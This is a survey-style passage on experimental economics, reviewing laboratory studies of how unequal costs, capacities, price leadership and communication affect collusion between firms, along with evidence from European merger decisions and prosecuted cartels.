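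How participants choose among many equilibria also matters. Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, ran convex-cost markets with two, three and four identical firms that stayed together for 50 periods. Average prices fell as the number of firms rose, but they remained well above the Walrasian price, at which price-taking firms would supply exactly what buyers demand (10 in the example). With more than two firms the most common market price was 24, which conventional equilibrium theory does not predict. Abbink and Brandts suggest that participants may have imitated successful rivals, or that 24 may have been a focal point, a choice that stands out from the others.

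Imitation would work differently in an unequal market. In the example with equal costs, a firm that serves all ten buyers at a price below 10 loses money while the firm it undercut earns nothing, so copying the more successful firm raises the price. Above 10 the undercutter does better, and copying lowers the price. Two imitators therefore end up near 10, although they could both charge 15 and earn twice as much. With unequal costs, serving all the buyers at 10 earns the low-cost firm 20 and loses the high-cost firm 20, so a firm can no longer judge its own best price from its rival's success. Imitation might therefore draw equal firms, but not unequal ones, to a middling price. This is a conjecture, but it would fit a market in which unequal pairs did at least as well as equal pairs.

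### Constant costs and the size of the gap

With constant unit costs, most of these special features disappear. In a single round, the low-cost firm should again charge about its rival's cost, so the size of its advantage affects its profit but not the price.

Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, compared three markets that differed only in the size of the low-cost firm's cost advantage. The high-cost firm's unit cost was the same in all three, so the predicted price was too. Average prices were further above the prediction when the cost gap was smaller. This supports the usual view that similar firms charge more. It also shows that prices responded gradually to the size of the gap, whereas quantity-setting pairs seem to respond abruptly to inequality. Dijkstra's literature survey includes a quantity-setting study by Phillips and co-authors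 (2011), in which the firms' products differed. Unequal costs reduced collusion in that study, but a smaller gap reduced it at least as much as a larger one.

Boone, Larrain Aylwin and colleagues (2012), in *Bertrand competition with asymmetric costs*, found laboratory support for the Nash prediction when firms have unequal constant costs. This is compatible with Dugar and Mitra's finding that the prediction is more accurate when the cost gap is wide, if the gap in Boone and colleagues' markets was wide enough.

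Dugar and Mitra explain the pattern through mistakes. They later built a model of quantal response equilibrium, in which participants choose better prices more often than worse ones without always choosing the best, and allow for the same imprecision in their rivals. The invented market from the first section, with 100 buyers who pay up to 10 and a high-cost firm with a unit cost of 4, shows why this raises prices most when the gap is small. The high-cost firm sells nothing in the Nash benchmark, so it loses nothing by posting a higher price now and then. The low-cost firm can charge just under 4 and be sure of every buyer, or gamble on a price just under 6 and sell only if its rival has posted 6 or more. The gamble pays if the chance of that is greater than

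(4 − own cost)/(6 − own cost).

For a high price to be worth trying, the low-cost firm needs a 67% chance that its rival will also price high at a cost of 0, 50% at a cost of 2, and 20% at a cost of 3.5. A firm with a small cost advantage has little to lose by trying a high price. If each firm notices that the other sometimes prices high, both have more reason to do so.

When the two firms have equal costs, the required chance falls to zero, because they earn nothing at the Nash price and so risk nothing by leaving it. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) had already found that the Nash prediction fails for two such firms, and they too suggested noisy pricing as the reason.

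Prices can be higher because of noise as well as collusion, meaning restraint for the sake of future profit. How the experimenters matched participants helps to tell the two apart. Dijkstra reports that in the 2009 experiment pairs stayed together and the computer randomly reassigned the costs every round. Neither member of a pair therefore had a lasting disadvantage, so the inequality was milder than in Argenton and Müller's markets. In 2013 Dugar and Mitra repeated the experiment with fixed costs and randomly changing partners, and again found higher prices when the cost gap was smaller.

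Participants who keep changing partners can hardly punish a rival who undercuts them or reward one who does not. Retaliation therefore cannot be the main cause of the higher prices in the second design, and noise is the better explanation. This also means that Dugar and Mitra's results do not strictly conflict with Argenton and Müller's. Dugar and Mitra show that participants lose little by gambling on a high price when the cost gap is small. Argenton and Müller studied lasting pairs that had to pick one of many stable prices, which is a different kind of gamble.

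### Guarantees to match a rival's price

Sellers can also try to remove the temptation to undercut by offering a price-matching guarantee, a promise to match any lower price that a customer finds elsewhere. A rival that cuts its price then wins no extra customers, because the other seller's price falls too. Pate and Datta (2006), in *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, tested whether this still works when one seller has lower costs.

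Ten computer-simulated buyers each bought one unit for up to $10 from the cheaper of two sellers, and divided equally between them when prices tied. The sellers knew each other's unit costs, which were $5 and $5, $2 and $5, or $2 and $8. Participants set a price in every period, and in the markets with guarantees they decided every fourth period whether to offer one. They changed partners every four periods, which limited what they could achieve through trust. Each session lasted 64 periods. Nobody could offer a guarantee in the first 16, which provided a baseline from the same participants.

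The profits per period, in dollars, show why the cost gap should matter:

| Unit costs | Low-cost seller, both charge 10 | Low-cost seller, just under rival's cost | High-cost seller, both charge 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 and 5 | 40 | about 30 | 25 |
| 2 and 8 | 40 | about 60 | 10 |

With costs of 2 and 5, the low-cost seller earns more by sharing the buyers at 10 than by driving its rival out, so Pate and Datta expect both sellers to offer guarantees. With costs of 2 and 8, the low-cost seller prefers to undercut its rival and take every buyer. They conclude that a guarantee is then no longer profitable for the high-cost seller, and that the price should fall to 8.

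That last step is less secure than the others. Under Pate and Datta's payoff rule, a seller with a guarantee keeps half the buyers at the matched price. If the high-cost seller offers a guarantee and honours it, a low-cost seller that cuts its price to $7.99 still serves only five buyers and earns about $30, less than the $40 it earns at a price of $10. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both sellers to offer guarantees and charge $10, even with the wide cost gap. The high-cost seller could still be deterred by the risk that its rival cuts the price anyway and forces it to sell at a loss.

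In the experiment, guarantees raised prices significantly when costs were equal, and also raised them at both levels of inequality, compared with markets where sellers could not offer them. But sellers with unequal costs used guarantees less, charged less on average and moved more slowly towards the collusive price. Pate and Datta conclude that cost differences alone may reduce collusion. The most informative comparison is between markets with costs of 5 and 5 and those with costs of 2 and 5, because the predicted price without guarantees is 5 in both. With costs of 2 and 8 it is already 8, so a guarantee has much less room to raise it.

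The experiment may also help explain why many sellers in real markets do not offer guarantees, even though theory suggests that they would gain from the higher prices. A seller facing a much more efficient rival may have good reason not to offer one.

### Pricing software

Calvano, Calzolari and co-authors (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation and increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. They learned to charge prices above the Nash benchmark without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others responded with a price war of limited length and then gradually returned to high prices. The result also held when the firms had unequal costs.

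These programs had far more rounds to learn than any laboratory participant, so they did not need an obvious price or division to start from. Their products also differed somewhat, so a program that undercut its rival won only some of the rival's buyers.

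## Whether the lower-cost firm moves first

In the experiments so far, both firms chose at the same time, without knowing what the other would do. Inequality might remove some of that uncertainty by settling which firm goes first. If the stronger firm announces its choice and the weaker one adapts, neither has to guess. Dijkstra cites a finding by Mouraviev and Rey that about a third of the cartel cases prosecuted by the European Commission involved a price leader.

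### Committing or waiting

Laboratory tests use a game that Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990. Each round has two periods. In the first, each firm either waits or commits to an output or price without knowing what its rival is doing. A firm that waits learns whether its rival committed, and to what, before it chooses in the second period. If only one firm commits, it becomes the leader and the other the follower.

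Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn’t*, used this game in a Cournot market with a price of 30 minus total output. One firm had a unit cost of 6 and the other of 8, and each could produce between 3 and 15 units. The main possibilities are these:

| | Low-cost output | High-cost output | Price | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Nash benchmark) | 9 | 7 | 14 | 72 | 42 |
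| Low-cost firm leads | 13 | 5 | 12 | 78 | 20 |
| High-cost firm leads | 7 | 10 | 13 | 49 | 50 |
| Both try to lead | 13 | 10 | 7 | 13 | −10 |

The leader commits to a large output, and the follower can only cut back to keep the price from falling further. Each firm would therefore like to lead, but if both try, both do badly. Waiting looks better than committing early to the Nash output, because a firm that waits can still produce that output if it is the best reply and can choose a different one if not.

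That leaves two plausible equilibria, one with each firm as leader. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance criterion selects the one that is safer when each firm is unsure what the other will do. When each firm has two options, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the firms' losses from abandoning their roles. On Fonseca and colleagues' figures, if the low-cost firm is supposed to lead, it loses 13 by waiting and the high-cost firm loses 30 by committing, which gives a product of 390. If the high-cost firm is supposed to lead, the losses are 8 and 36, which gives 288. The low-cost firm should therefore lead.

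The figure of 13 is based on the leader earning 85, which is right if the follower produces 4.5 units. With whole units, the leader earns 78, as in the table, and could earn 84 by producing 12. The prediction still holds after this correction, because the products are then 300 and 200.

### Leading with quantities

Thirty participants played the game for 20 rounds, and another thirty played an ordinary Cournot market with the same costs. All participants kept their roles but faced a new, randomly chosen rival every round, so lasting collusion was not possible. The experiment tests only whether unequal costs produce a leader.

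Firms rarely played as predicted. The low-cost firm led in 94 of 300 plays and the high-cost firm in 53. Both firms committed early in 107 and both waited in 46, so just over half of plays were simultaneous. Low-cost firms committed early more often than high-cost firms (201 times against 160), but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann with equal costs, 47% of plays had a leader and a follower, only slightly below the 49% with unequal costs.

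Firms that committed early seldom acted like leaders. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 8.99 units on average, almost exactly the Nash quantity of 9, and chose the predicted leader quantity of 13 in only 16 of 201 cases. High-cost firms that committed early produced 8.26 on average, between their Nash quantity of 7 and their leader quantity of 10.

Seven of the few low-cost firms that committed to 13 units faced a rival that had waited. These rivals produced 7.6 units on average instead of about 5. At that output the leader earns about 45, much less than the 72 it would earn at the Nash benchmark. The replies varied widely, so a few rivals with very high output probably raised the average. Followers in earlier equal-cost experiments had often punished large leaders in this way. Fonseca and colleagues found less of this punishment and suggest that people resent a rival's advantage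 less when the rules have already made the firms unequal.

Fonseca and colleagues also calculated that when both firms committed early, a firm could have raised its profit by 12.5%, or about £0.35 in cash, by waiting and making its best reply. That is a weak incentive, although people in ordinary Cournot experiments usually reach the Nash output with equally weak ones. Kecinski (2018), in *Inequality Aversion Dominates Competitive Behavior in Dynamic Sequential Duopolies*, found a similar result in a game where firms moved in sequence and could invest in lowering their costs. In theory the first mover would earn much more, but the most common outcome was again the Cournot one.

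Even if the low-cost firm had succeeded in leading, the firms would not have restrained output. When it leads with 13 units, total output rises from 16 to 18 and joint profit falls from 114 to 98.

### Leading with prices

Price leadership works the other way. Fonseca (2019), in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*, ran the same game with two firms whose products differed somewhat. Each firm sold 20 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. The unit costs were 2 and 8. If one firm raises its price, the other does best to raise its own by about a quarter as much, so a leader that commits to a high price draws the follower up with it. The payoff table in the manuscript version, *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), gives these profits:

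| | Low-cost price | High-cost price | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once (Nash benchmark) | 15 | 17 | 176 | 96 |
| Low-cost firm leads | 16 | 18 | 181 | 100 |
| High-cost firm leads | 16 | 20 | 196 | 97 |
| Highest joint profit | 21 | 23 | 200 | 113 |

Both firms gain regardless of which one leads, but each would rather follow. Risk dominance again selects the low-cost firm as leader. To show this, Fonseca starts with firms that consider all of their rival's options equally likely and gradually shifts the weight to the actual game. Leadership by the low-cost firm becomes an equilibrium when the actual game has a weight of 7%, while leadership by the high-cost firm does so only at 71%. The low-cost firm risks little by committing to 16, because 16 is also its best reply if the high-cost firm has committed to 20.

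Fonseca expected this equilibrium, in which the low-cost firm leads, to appeal to people who dislike unequal profits because it minimizes the gap between the firms. In the payoff table, the gap is 81 when the low-cost firm leads, 99 when the high-cost firm leads and 80 when both choose at once, so the low-cost firm's leadership gives the smaller gap only in comparison with the high-cost firm's. It also does not give the higher total profit of the two, as Fonseca also states, since the firms earn 281 together when the low-cost firm leads and 293 when the high-cost firm does. Any advantage of the low-cost firm's leadership is therefore that both firms earn slightly more than at the Nash benchmark.

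Participants played 30 rounds. In six sessions they changed partners at random every round, and in another six pairs they kept the same partner throughout. The orders of moves, next to those from the quantity experiment, were as follows:

| | Quantities, changing partners | Prices, changing partners | Prices, same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit early | 36% | 6% | 8% |
| Low-cost firm leads | 31% | 23% | 44% |
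| High-cost firm leads | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| Both wait | 15% | 61% | 43% |

Too many quantity-setters committed early because they wanted to lead, and too many price-setters waited because they wanted to follow. With changing partners, the low-cost firm led no more often in prices than in quantities. It led much more often with a lasting partner, which gave the pair time to settle into the roles. That comparison is rough because it rests on six pairs, and because the lasting pairs played at Royal Holloway in 2004 and the others at Exeter in 2009. Low-cost firms priced early more often than high-cost firms in both groups, but the difference was no longer significant over the last ten rounds.

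The prices fit the theory better than Fonseca concludes. The article gives 16 as the low-cost firm's Nash price and 15 as its predicted price as leader, and so finds that very few leaders priced as predicted. But in the payoff table and the article's own summary of average prices, 15 is the Nash price and 16 is the leader's price. On that reading, 103 of the 266 early prices that low-cost firms set with changing partners matched the prediction of 16 exactly, and only 22 were lower. These early prices averaged 17.70, compared with 16.11 when both firms waited. High-cost firms that priced early were more cautious and most often chose 17, their Nash price.

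Low-cost firms did not earn more by leading, however. With changing partners, they earned 175 on average when they priced early and 180 when both firms waited. High-cost firms earned 105 as followers and 99 when both waited. The follower gained about as much as theory predicted, but the leader lost about as much as theory predicted it would gain, partly because many leaders priced above 16. Waiting was also safer for firms that wanted to see the rival's price first, which Fonseca suggests is one reason it was popular.

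Of the six pairs that stayed together, one colluded fully. In 21 rounds its members charged 21 and 23, the prices that maximize joint profit, with both firms waiting and neither leading. Full collusion raises joint profit by 41 over the Nash benchmark, while leadership by the low-cost firm raises it by only 9, so a pair that can collude fully has little reason to rely on leadership. The other pairs showed little sign of collusion, and average prices were not significantly higher with lasting partners than with changing ones.

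### Firms of unequal size

Firms can also differ in how much they can sell. Deneckere and Kovenock (1992) studied a price-setting market with limited capacities. They showed that, for capacities where simultaneous pricing has no stable price, the large firm earns the same whether it leads, follows or moves at the same time as its rival. The small firm strictly prefers to follow, because it can undercut the leader's high price and sell its full capacity. The large firm is therefore the natural leader.

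Datta's Purdue University dissertation, *Essays on pricing in experimental duopoly markets*, tested a similar model with two sellers of the same good. Whatever the size difference, leadership by the large firm was one of the two most common orders of moves. Prices did not fully match the theory but were close to it when the large firm led. In *Price leadership and firm size asymmetry*, Mago (formerly Datta) and Dechenaux (2009) again found that the large firm often led, though simultaneous moves were also common. Firms of similar size tended to wait, while firms of very different size often both priced early. A firm's profit in one round also influenced whether it committed in the next, which kept the pairs from settling into the predicted roles.

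Prices were higher when firms moved one after the other than when they moved at the same time, and also when the size difference was large. Mago and Dechenaux conclude that leadership by either firm raises prices, and more so when the firms are very unequal. This is the clearest case in these experiments of inequality making leadership more harmful to buyers. But the firms chose their own timing, so some of the difference may come from participants who went first because they were already willing to price high.

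### What the follower gets

Experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning the roles. Dijkstra's survey reports that in such experiments leadership raised prices when firms set prices, and raised output when firms set quantities. The payoffs above suggest that this is because followers gain from being led when firms set prices, and so have reason to go along, but lose when firms set quantities, and so have reason to resist. In the quantity-setting market, for example, the high-cost firm's profit falls from 42 to 20 when it is led.

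Dijkstra's own experiment varied how much the follower gained. Two firms competed in the costless market from the previous section, with prices from 3 to 12, and a fixed rule divided the sale if they charged the same price. Each match had a continuation probability of 0.7, and participants played eight or nine matches with different partners. A leader cannot profit from undercutting, because the follower sees the lower price and undercuts it in the same round. Only the follower's temptation matters, so theory predicts that collusion becomes easier as the follower's share grows. The minimum discount factors below are for a common price of 12:

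| Order of moves | Split at equal prices | Minimum discount factor | Rounds with a common price above 3 | Average market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 50/50 | 0.53 | 15% | 4.52 |
| Simultaneous | 30/70 | 0.73 | 13% | 4.07 |
| Leader, then follower | 50/50 | 0.53 | 54% | 7.32 |
| Leader, then follower | 30/70 | 0.29 | 29% | 6.04 |
| Leader, then follower | 70/30 | 0.73 | 14% | 5.14 |

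With an equal split of the market, leadership more than tripled the rate at which firms charged a common high price. The minimum discount factor was the same with and without a leader, so the benefit must come from removing the guesswork in choosing a common price. As the theory predicts, firms colluded less when the follower got only 30% of the market. Followers undercut 65% of the leaders who set a price above 3, and more than half of the time leaders did not try such a price. Contrary to the theory, followers with 70% also colluded less than followers with half. Dijkstra attributes this to a dislike of unequal profits, which here would affect the leader, who has the smaller share. The firms differed only in market share, so the experiment shows how unequal shares interact with leadership but not what a cost difference would do.

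In some settings, each firm would rather have another firm lead. In *Endogenous Price Leadership* (Güth, Pull and colleagues, 2014), three firms with low, medium and high costs chose a leader, which set the price for all three and served whatever demand the other two left. All three firms earn more with a leader than at the competitive price. The price is highest when the low-cost firm leads, but that firm would earn slightly more if the medium-cost firm led.

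When the participants voted, the low-cost firm became leader in 38% of all rounds and 49% of the last three. Another treatment allowed a form of side payment. Each firm named a sum, the lowest bidder became leader, and the others paid it the difference between their bids and its own. In theory, the low-cost firm will bid nothing and lead. Instead it asked for 540 on average, about three times as much as either rival, and led in only 17% of rounds. The high-cost firm, whose leadership raised the price least, led in 47%.

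## Unequal firms that can talk and make agreements

A price leader shows its rival its intentions by committing to a price. Firms can also announce a price without committing to it, or meet and discuss what to charge. The more freely they talk, the easier it should be to agree, but the greater their risk of prosecution. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested how much communication firms need before they can collude, and whether unequal firms need more of it.

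### Announcing a price or talking freely

The 242 participants, students at Chapman University, formed 101 markets of two, three or four sellers. Each group stayed together for at least 40 rounds, after which every round had an 80% chance of leading to another. At a price of P, simulated buyers wanted 150 − P units. Each seller chose a price and the most units it was willing to sell, so it could leave some buyers to a rival.

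A seller could produce a limited number of units at a cost of 10 each, and every further unit cost 54. Two equal firms had 12 cheap units each. In the unequal market, the low-cost firm had 18 and the high-cost firm had 6, and both knew this. The Nash benchmark price is 54 or 55 in every market. Joint profit is highest at a price of 102, where buyers take 48 units.

With these costs, the low-cost firm gains as much from collusion as its rival and is no more tempted to deviate, which removes two of the usual reasons why unequal firms might collude less. If both firms in the unequal market charge 102 and sell 24 units each, the low-cost firm earns 1,944 a round instead of the 792 it would earn at a price of 54, and the high-cost firm earns 1,416 instead of 264. Each gains 1,152. Either could add 1,151 to its profit for one round by charging 101 and taking all the buyers. If the price then stayed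 at 54 permanently, both firms would have the same minimum discount factor, 0.50. The firms would still have to settle how to divide the market. Equal sales give them equal gains, but equal profits would require the low-cost firm to sell only 18.5 units and leave 29.5 to its rival.

Harrington and colleagues show that theory does not determine how firms divide sales either. If a deviation ends collusion permanently, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two firms' gains from agreeing, splits sales equally. Firms could instead make a deviator sell nothing for one round and then resume collusion. This punishment hurts the low-cost firm more, because it loses the profit on more low-cost units. Under this punishment, firms can hold the price at 102 only if the high-cost firm gets at least 50.4% of sales and the low-cost firm at least 40.3%.

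Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could post one non-binding price before each round. A third set had a minute of written chat before each round and could discuss anything except their names and side payments outside the laboratory. The table gives average market prices in rounds 21 to 40. For pairs, it also gives the percentage of those rounds in which both firms charged the same price above 55.

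| | No messages | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 69.5 (18%) | 79.5 (45%) | 98.9 (92%) |
| Two unequal firms | 63.0 (9%) | 70.6 (15%) | 99.5 (55%) |
| Three equal firms | 56.3 | 57.7 | not run |
| Four equal firms | not run | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Without messages, unequal pairs charged less than equal pairs. The difference is not statistically significant when each pair counts as one observation, but it is in a regression on individual rounds.

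With announcements, five of the twelve equal pairs settled on high, identical prices, while five others stayed near the competitive price apart from a few failed attempts to raise it. Because the results were so divided, the average price increase of 10 was not statistically significant. In the unequal pairs the increase of about 8 was significant, but the two firms were hardly more likely than before to charge the same price.

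Unequal firms might collude at different prices or by taking turns. Harrington and colleagues therefore also looked for high and steady joint profits, which any lasting arrangement would produce. Four of the equal pairs with announcements had higher and steadier profits than any equal pair without messages. No unequal pair stood out in this way. The higher prices in the unequal markets may therefore come from firms that tried to raise the price when their rival did not follow. Buyers still paid more, so a high average price alone is poor evidence of collusion.

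Harrington and colleagues attribute the contrast to what participants could announce. Two equal firms need to agree only on a common price, because an equal split of sales is the obvious division. Unequal firms may want a different division, which would require agreeing on quantities too. For example, to give the high-cost firm 60% of sales at a price of 102, the low-cost firm has to limit itself to 19 units, but participants could announce only prices. This does not fully explain why unequal pairs failed to settle for equal sales, which would have been far better for both firms than competing. Argenton and Müller's unequal pairs had no trouble keeping prices up. They could not limit their sales, so a common price also fixed the division. Perhaps the freedom to choose another division made the equal one less obvious to Harrington and colleagues' pairs.

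With three or four firms, announcements had almost no effect, even though the firms were equal. When there are only two firms, one that announces a high price has to convince only its rival, but in a group of three, each rival must also believe that the other was convinced.

### How the pairs that talked divided the market

Free-form chat brought prices close to 102 in equal pairs, unequal pairs and groups of four. Compared with announcements, it raised prices more in unequal pairs (by about 29) than in equal pairs (by about 19).

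The unequal pairs were less uniform than their average suggests. Eleven of the twelve equal pairs charged identical prices from round 27 or earlier. Among the twelve unequal pairs, seven settled on identical prices near 102 and three found another arrangement:

- One pair took turns selling at 102, with the other firm sitting out.
- In another, the low-cost firm charged 90 and the high-cost firm charged 82 but sold only 42 units, which left 18 buyers for its rival. Each firm earned 1,440. Their joint profit was 14% below the maximum.
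- The third pair took turns selling at 145, where hardly anyone bought. The low-cost firm earned 335 a round, less than half of what it would have earned in open competition.

That last pair raises the average price. Without it, the unequal pairs with chat averaged 95.5. Of the remaining two pairs, one had high prices without a recognizable pattern and the other averaged only 68.6.

According to *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), experiments of this kind show that tacit collusion fails between unequal firms, but not what successful collusion would look like. The chat markets give at least a partial answer. Of the seven pairs with identical prices, three split sales equally, and in the other four the low-cost firm's share was 38% to 47%. Two of these four came close to equal profits. Across all twelve pairs, the low-cost firm earned about 1,500 a round and the high-cost firm about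 1,290. Compared with their profits at a price of 54, the high-cost firm gained about 1,025 from collusion and the low-cost firm only about 700.

Once both firms are using all their low-cost units, moving a sale from one to the other transfers 48 of profit without reducing their joint profit, so such generosity works like a side payment. Harrington and colleagues call the inequality between their firms very mild, and suggest testing cost differences that apply to every unit. They also point out that price announcements seem to have worked in the American airline industry, whose firms differ much more than those in the experiment did. No group in the experiment had three or more unequal firms, so the success of chat in groups of four was shown only for equal firms. Unlike members of a real cartel, participants did not risk a fine for talking.

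### Bargaining when every shifted unit costs money

When firms choose quantities and one has a higher cost on every unit, splitting output evenly raises their total cost. Fischer and Normann ran such a market with two firms and no side payments. Pairs that could not communicate competed, but when participants could talk, the high-cost firm gained at the low-cost firm's expense.

Standard bargaining theory would not lead one to expect this. In Mason's market, where the price is 4 − Q/24 and the firms' unit costs are 0 and 1/2, the main possibilities are these:

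| | Low-cost output | High-cost output | Low-cost profit | High-cost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (Nash benchmark) | 36 | 24 | 54 | 24 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 28.0 | 17.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 |
| Equal gains over the benchmark | 27.7 | 17.6 | 58.5 | 28.4 |
| Equal output at a price of 2 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 36 |

The second and third rows come from bargaining solutions that start from what each firm would earn without an agreement. The two rows hardly differ. In both, both firms gain, and the high-cost firm cuts its output by a larger proportion than its rival. Equal output leaves the low-cost firm 6 worse off and the high-cost firm 12 better off, though it sounds fairer to many people. If a high-cost participant argued for equal output and the low-cost participant gave in, the result would fit Fischer and Normann's finding that bargaining solutions do not predict the collusive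 outcomes satisfactorily.

Fischer and Normann also assigned the low-cost role at random in some cases and by contest in others. Low-cost firms earned more when the participant had won the role. The payoffs were presumably the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects what participants considered fair. A participant who has earned an advantage may feel entitled to a larger share, and the rival may find it harder to object. This supports Mason's suggestion that a dislike of unequal profits affects how unequal pairs behave, although the pairs here could talk. It also suggests that experiments with randomly assigned costs may understate what efficient firms can obtain in real industries, where managers usually believe they earned their advantage.

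### Starting to cooperate and keeping it up

An agreement between unequal partners can fail because nobody takes the first step or because someone breaks it later. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, separated these two causes in an experiment on competitors who can share knowledge. Unlike a market experiment, theirs has no prices or buyers, and participants cooperate by giving away an advantage instead of holding back output.

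The 118 participants, students at the University of Texas at Dallas, played a series of matches with changing partners. In each match, player A began with more ideas than player B and decided whether to share them all. If A shared them, the players then took turns. On each turn, the player had a 90% chance of getting a new idea, and could share it or keep it. The match ended when a player got no idea or kept one.

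A stock of n ideas had a value of 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, so each new idea added less value than the one before. A player's payoff was 5/8 of the value of its own stock, plus 3/8 of any lead in value over its partner. Suppose A has three ideas and B has none. If A keeps them to itself, it earns 0.58. If it shares, and both players continue sharing for as long as they can, it expects to earn 0.54. With two ideas, A earns 0.44 by keeping them and expects 0.52 from sharing. In theory, A should start sharing when it is two ideas ahead but not when it is three ahead.

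An increase in A's stock raises the stakes as well as the lead. To separate the two, Ganglmair and Holcomb compared treatments in which A had the same number of ideas and B had different numbers:

| A's ideas at the start | B's ideas at the start | A's lead | How often A shared at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 79.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 64.4% |

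A lead of two ideas did not affect sharing, while a lead of three reduced it by 30 percentage points. The theory predicts this pattern, but it also predicts that nobody would share in the last row, where nearly two-thirds did. The drop came mainly from participants who were generally reluctant to share. When the lead was three, they shared in only 37% of their first decisions, against about 90% for the other participants. Each treatment had only two separate groups of participants. In a test that allows for this, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is 5.6%.

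Once A had shared, the initial lead did not predict who would stop sharing. In round 2, B shared between 82% and 98% of the time, depending on the treatment, and in round 3 A shared between 90% and 97% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly between treatments in which A began with the same number of ideas. Across 3,118 later decisions in 474 matches, the best predictor of whether players kept sharing was whether they expected their partner to do so.

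This is weaker evidence about lasting inequality than it seems. When A shares its whole stock, the lead disappears, so a pair that began with three ideas and none is in the same position as a pair that began with three and two. In the experiment, the past inequality left no detectable resentment. But firms with unequal costs remain unequal after they agree, and the low-cost firm may keep wondering whether it would do better alone.

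The matches that continued were also not a random sample, since reluctant participants had often dropped out at the first step when the lead was large. This makes it easier for the lead to appear unimportant, not harder as Ganglmair and Holcomb argue. If the remaining pairs are more cooperative, they will defect less, which could hide any harm the lead does later. A more convincing defence is that they still found no effect of the lead after controlling for each participant's general willingness to share.

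Participants in this game could not talk, and Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest that partners would need a lot of communication to overcome a large gap. They also recommend pilot projects and disclosure in stages, so that the stronger partner risks less with its first move.

### Merger cases and prosecuted cartels

If unequal firms can collude only when they talk, tacit collusion in real industries should occur mainly between similar firms, and cartels should include many dissimilar ones. Because tacit collusion is legal and leaves no court cases, Davies and colleagues studied it indirectly, through the European Commission's merger decisions. Among 2,425 decisions from 1990 to 2004, they picked out the mergers in which the Commission had seriously considered whether the remaining firms would collude tacitly. These mergers affected 386 separate markets. The Commission intervened to prevent tacit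 collusion in 11% of them and dominance by a single firm in another 19%. With one exception, it never expected tacit collusion among more than two major firms.

After excluding markets where easy entry or some other condition ruled out concern, Davies and colleagues could predict 80% of the decisions from the combined market share of the two largest firms and the ratio between their shares. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, illustrate the role of the ratio with a merger that leaves the largest firm with 45% of the market. If the second firm is nearly as large, the model predicts that the Commission will object because of tacit collusion. If the second firm is small, it predicts an objection that the largest firm is dominant. If the second firm is of intermediate size, the Commission is likely to do nothing, because that firm is large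 enough to restrain the first but too different in size to collude with it.

These decisions record what the Commission believed, and Davies and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been wrong. Its officials already knew the theory, so the agreement between their decisions and the laboratory results is not independent confirmation. The Commission also became more reluctant to act on this ground. In 13 comparable mergers between May 2004 and mid-2007, which affected 274 markets, it cited possible tacit collusion as a reason to intervene in only two.

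Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. They had six members on average, with a median of five. Judged by the shares of their two largest members, only five cartels resembled the markets in which the Commission feared tacit collusion. Another eleven resembled markets with a single dominant firm, and the remaining 25 would have raised neither concern. In some cartels, the largest member made about half of the cartel's sales and the next largest 20% or less. These are shares of the cartel's sales, not the whole market. The difference is usually small because the typical cartel covered about 90% of its market, but seven covered less than 70%.

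Talk plausibly explains the contrast. In Harrington and colleagues' markets, groups of three equal firms that could not communicate priced near the competitive level, while groups of four that could chat charged almost the monopoly price. Unequal pairs reached stable arrangements only when they could discuss them. Davies and Olczak themselves conclude that communication may considerably increase both the number of firms that can collude and how unequal they can be.

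The contrast could also arise from which cartels end up in court. Large and unequal cartels could be easier to catch, because more people might report them and members who feel cheated by the division may be more willing to do so. Two similar firms that can keep prices high without meeting have little reason to break the law, so they may rarely form cartels. The sample would then contain few small, equal cartels even if such firms collude more than any others. Davies and Olczak also mention, citing Levenstein and Suslow's survey of cartel research, that a cartel that keeps prices high may allow more firms to survive, so the number of members may partly be a result of the collusion.

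## Unequal capacities in markets with two and three firms

A merger removes one firm from the market and usually makes the remaining firms less equal. Merger decisions and cartel cases provide little evidence of how much each change matters, because the two nearly always occur together. Fonseca and Normann separated them by comparing laboratory markets with two or three firms of equal or unequal capacity. All the markets had the same total capacity and number of buyers.

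The firms in these markets differed only in capacity, the amount they could sell. A merger creates this kind of inequality directly, because it pools the capacities of two firms. Unequal capacities also leave firms with little to disagree about. All firms have zero costs and earn most when everyone charges 100, the highest price buyers will pay, and firms that charge the same price divide the buyers in proportion to capacity. Mason and colleagues' pairs had unequal costs and no such obvious way to share the market. Fonseca and Normann comment that colluding in the markets with unequal capacities is "probably not much of a coordination problem". If unequal capacities still lower prices, the cause should be the firms' incentives to undercut each other rather than difficulty in agreeing on terms.

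### Four ways to divide 402 units

Fonseca and Normann ran four markets, each with 300 buyers. In the first, three firms could each sell 134 units. The second was the market that would result if two of these firms merged, with one firm able to sell 268 units and the other 134. In the third, two firms had 201 units each, which a competition authority could bring about by making the merged firm transfer 67 units of capacity to its rival. In the fourth, three firms had 160, 134 and 108 units, and a merger between the largest and the smallest would again produce firms with 268 and 134.

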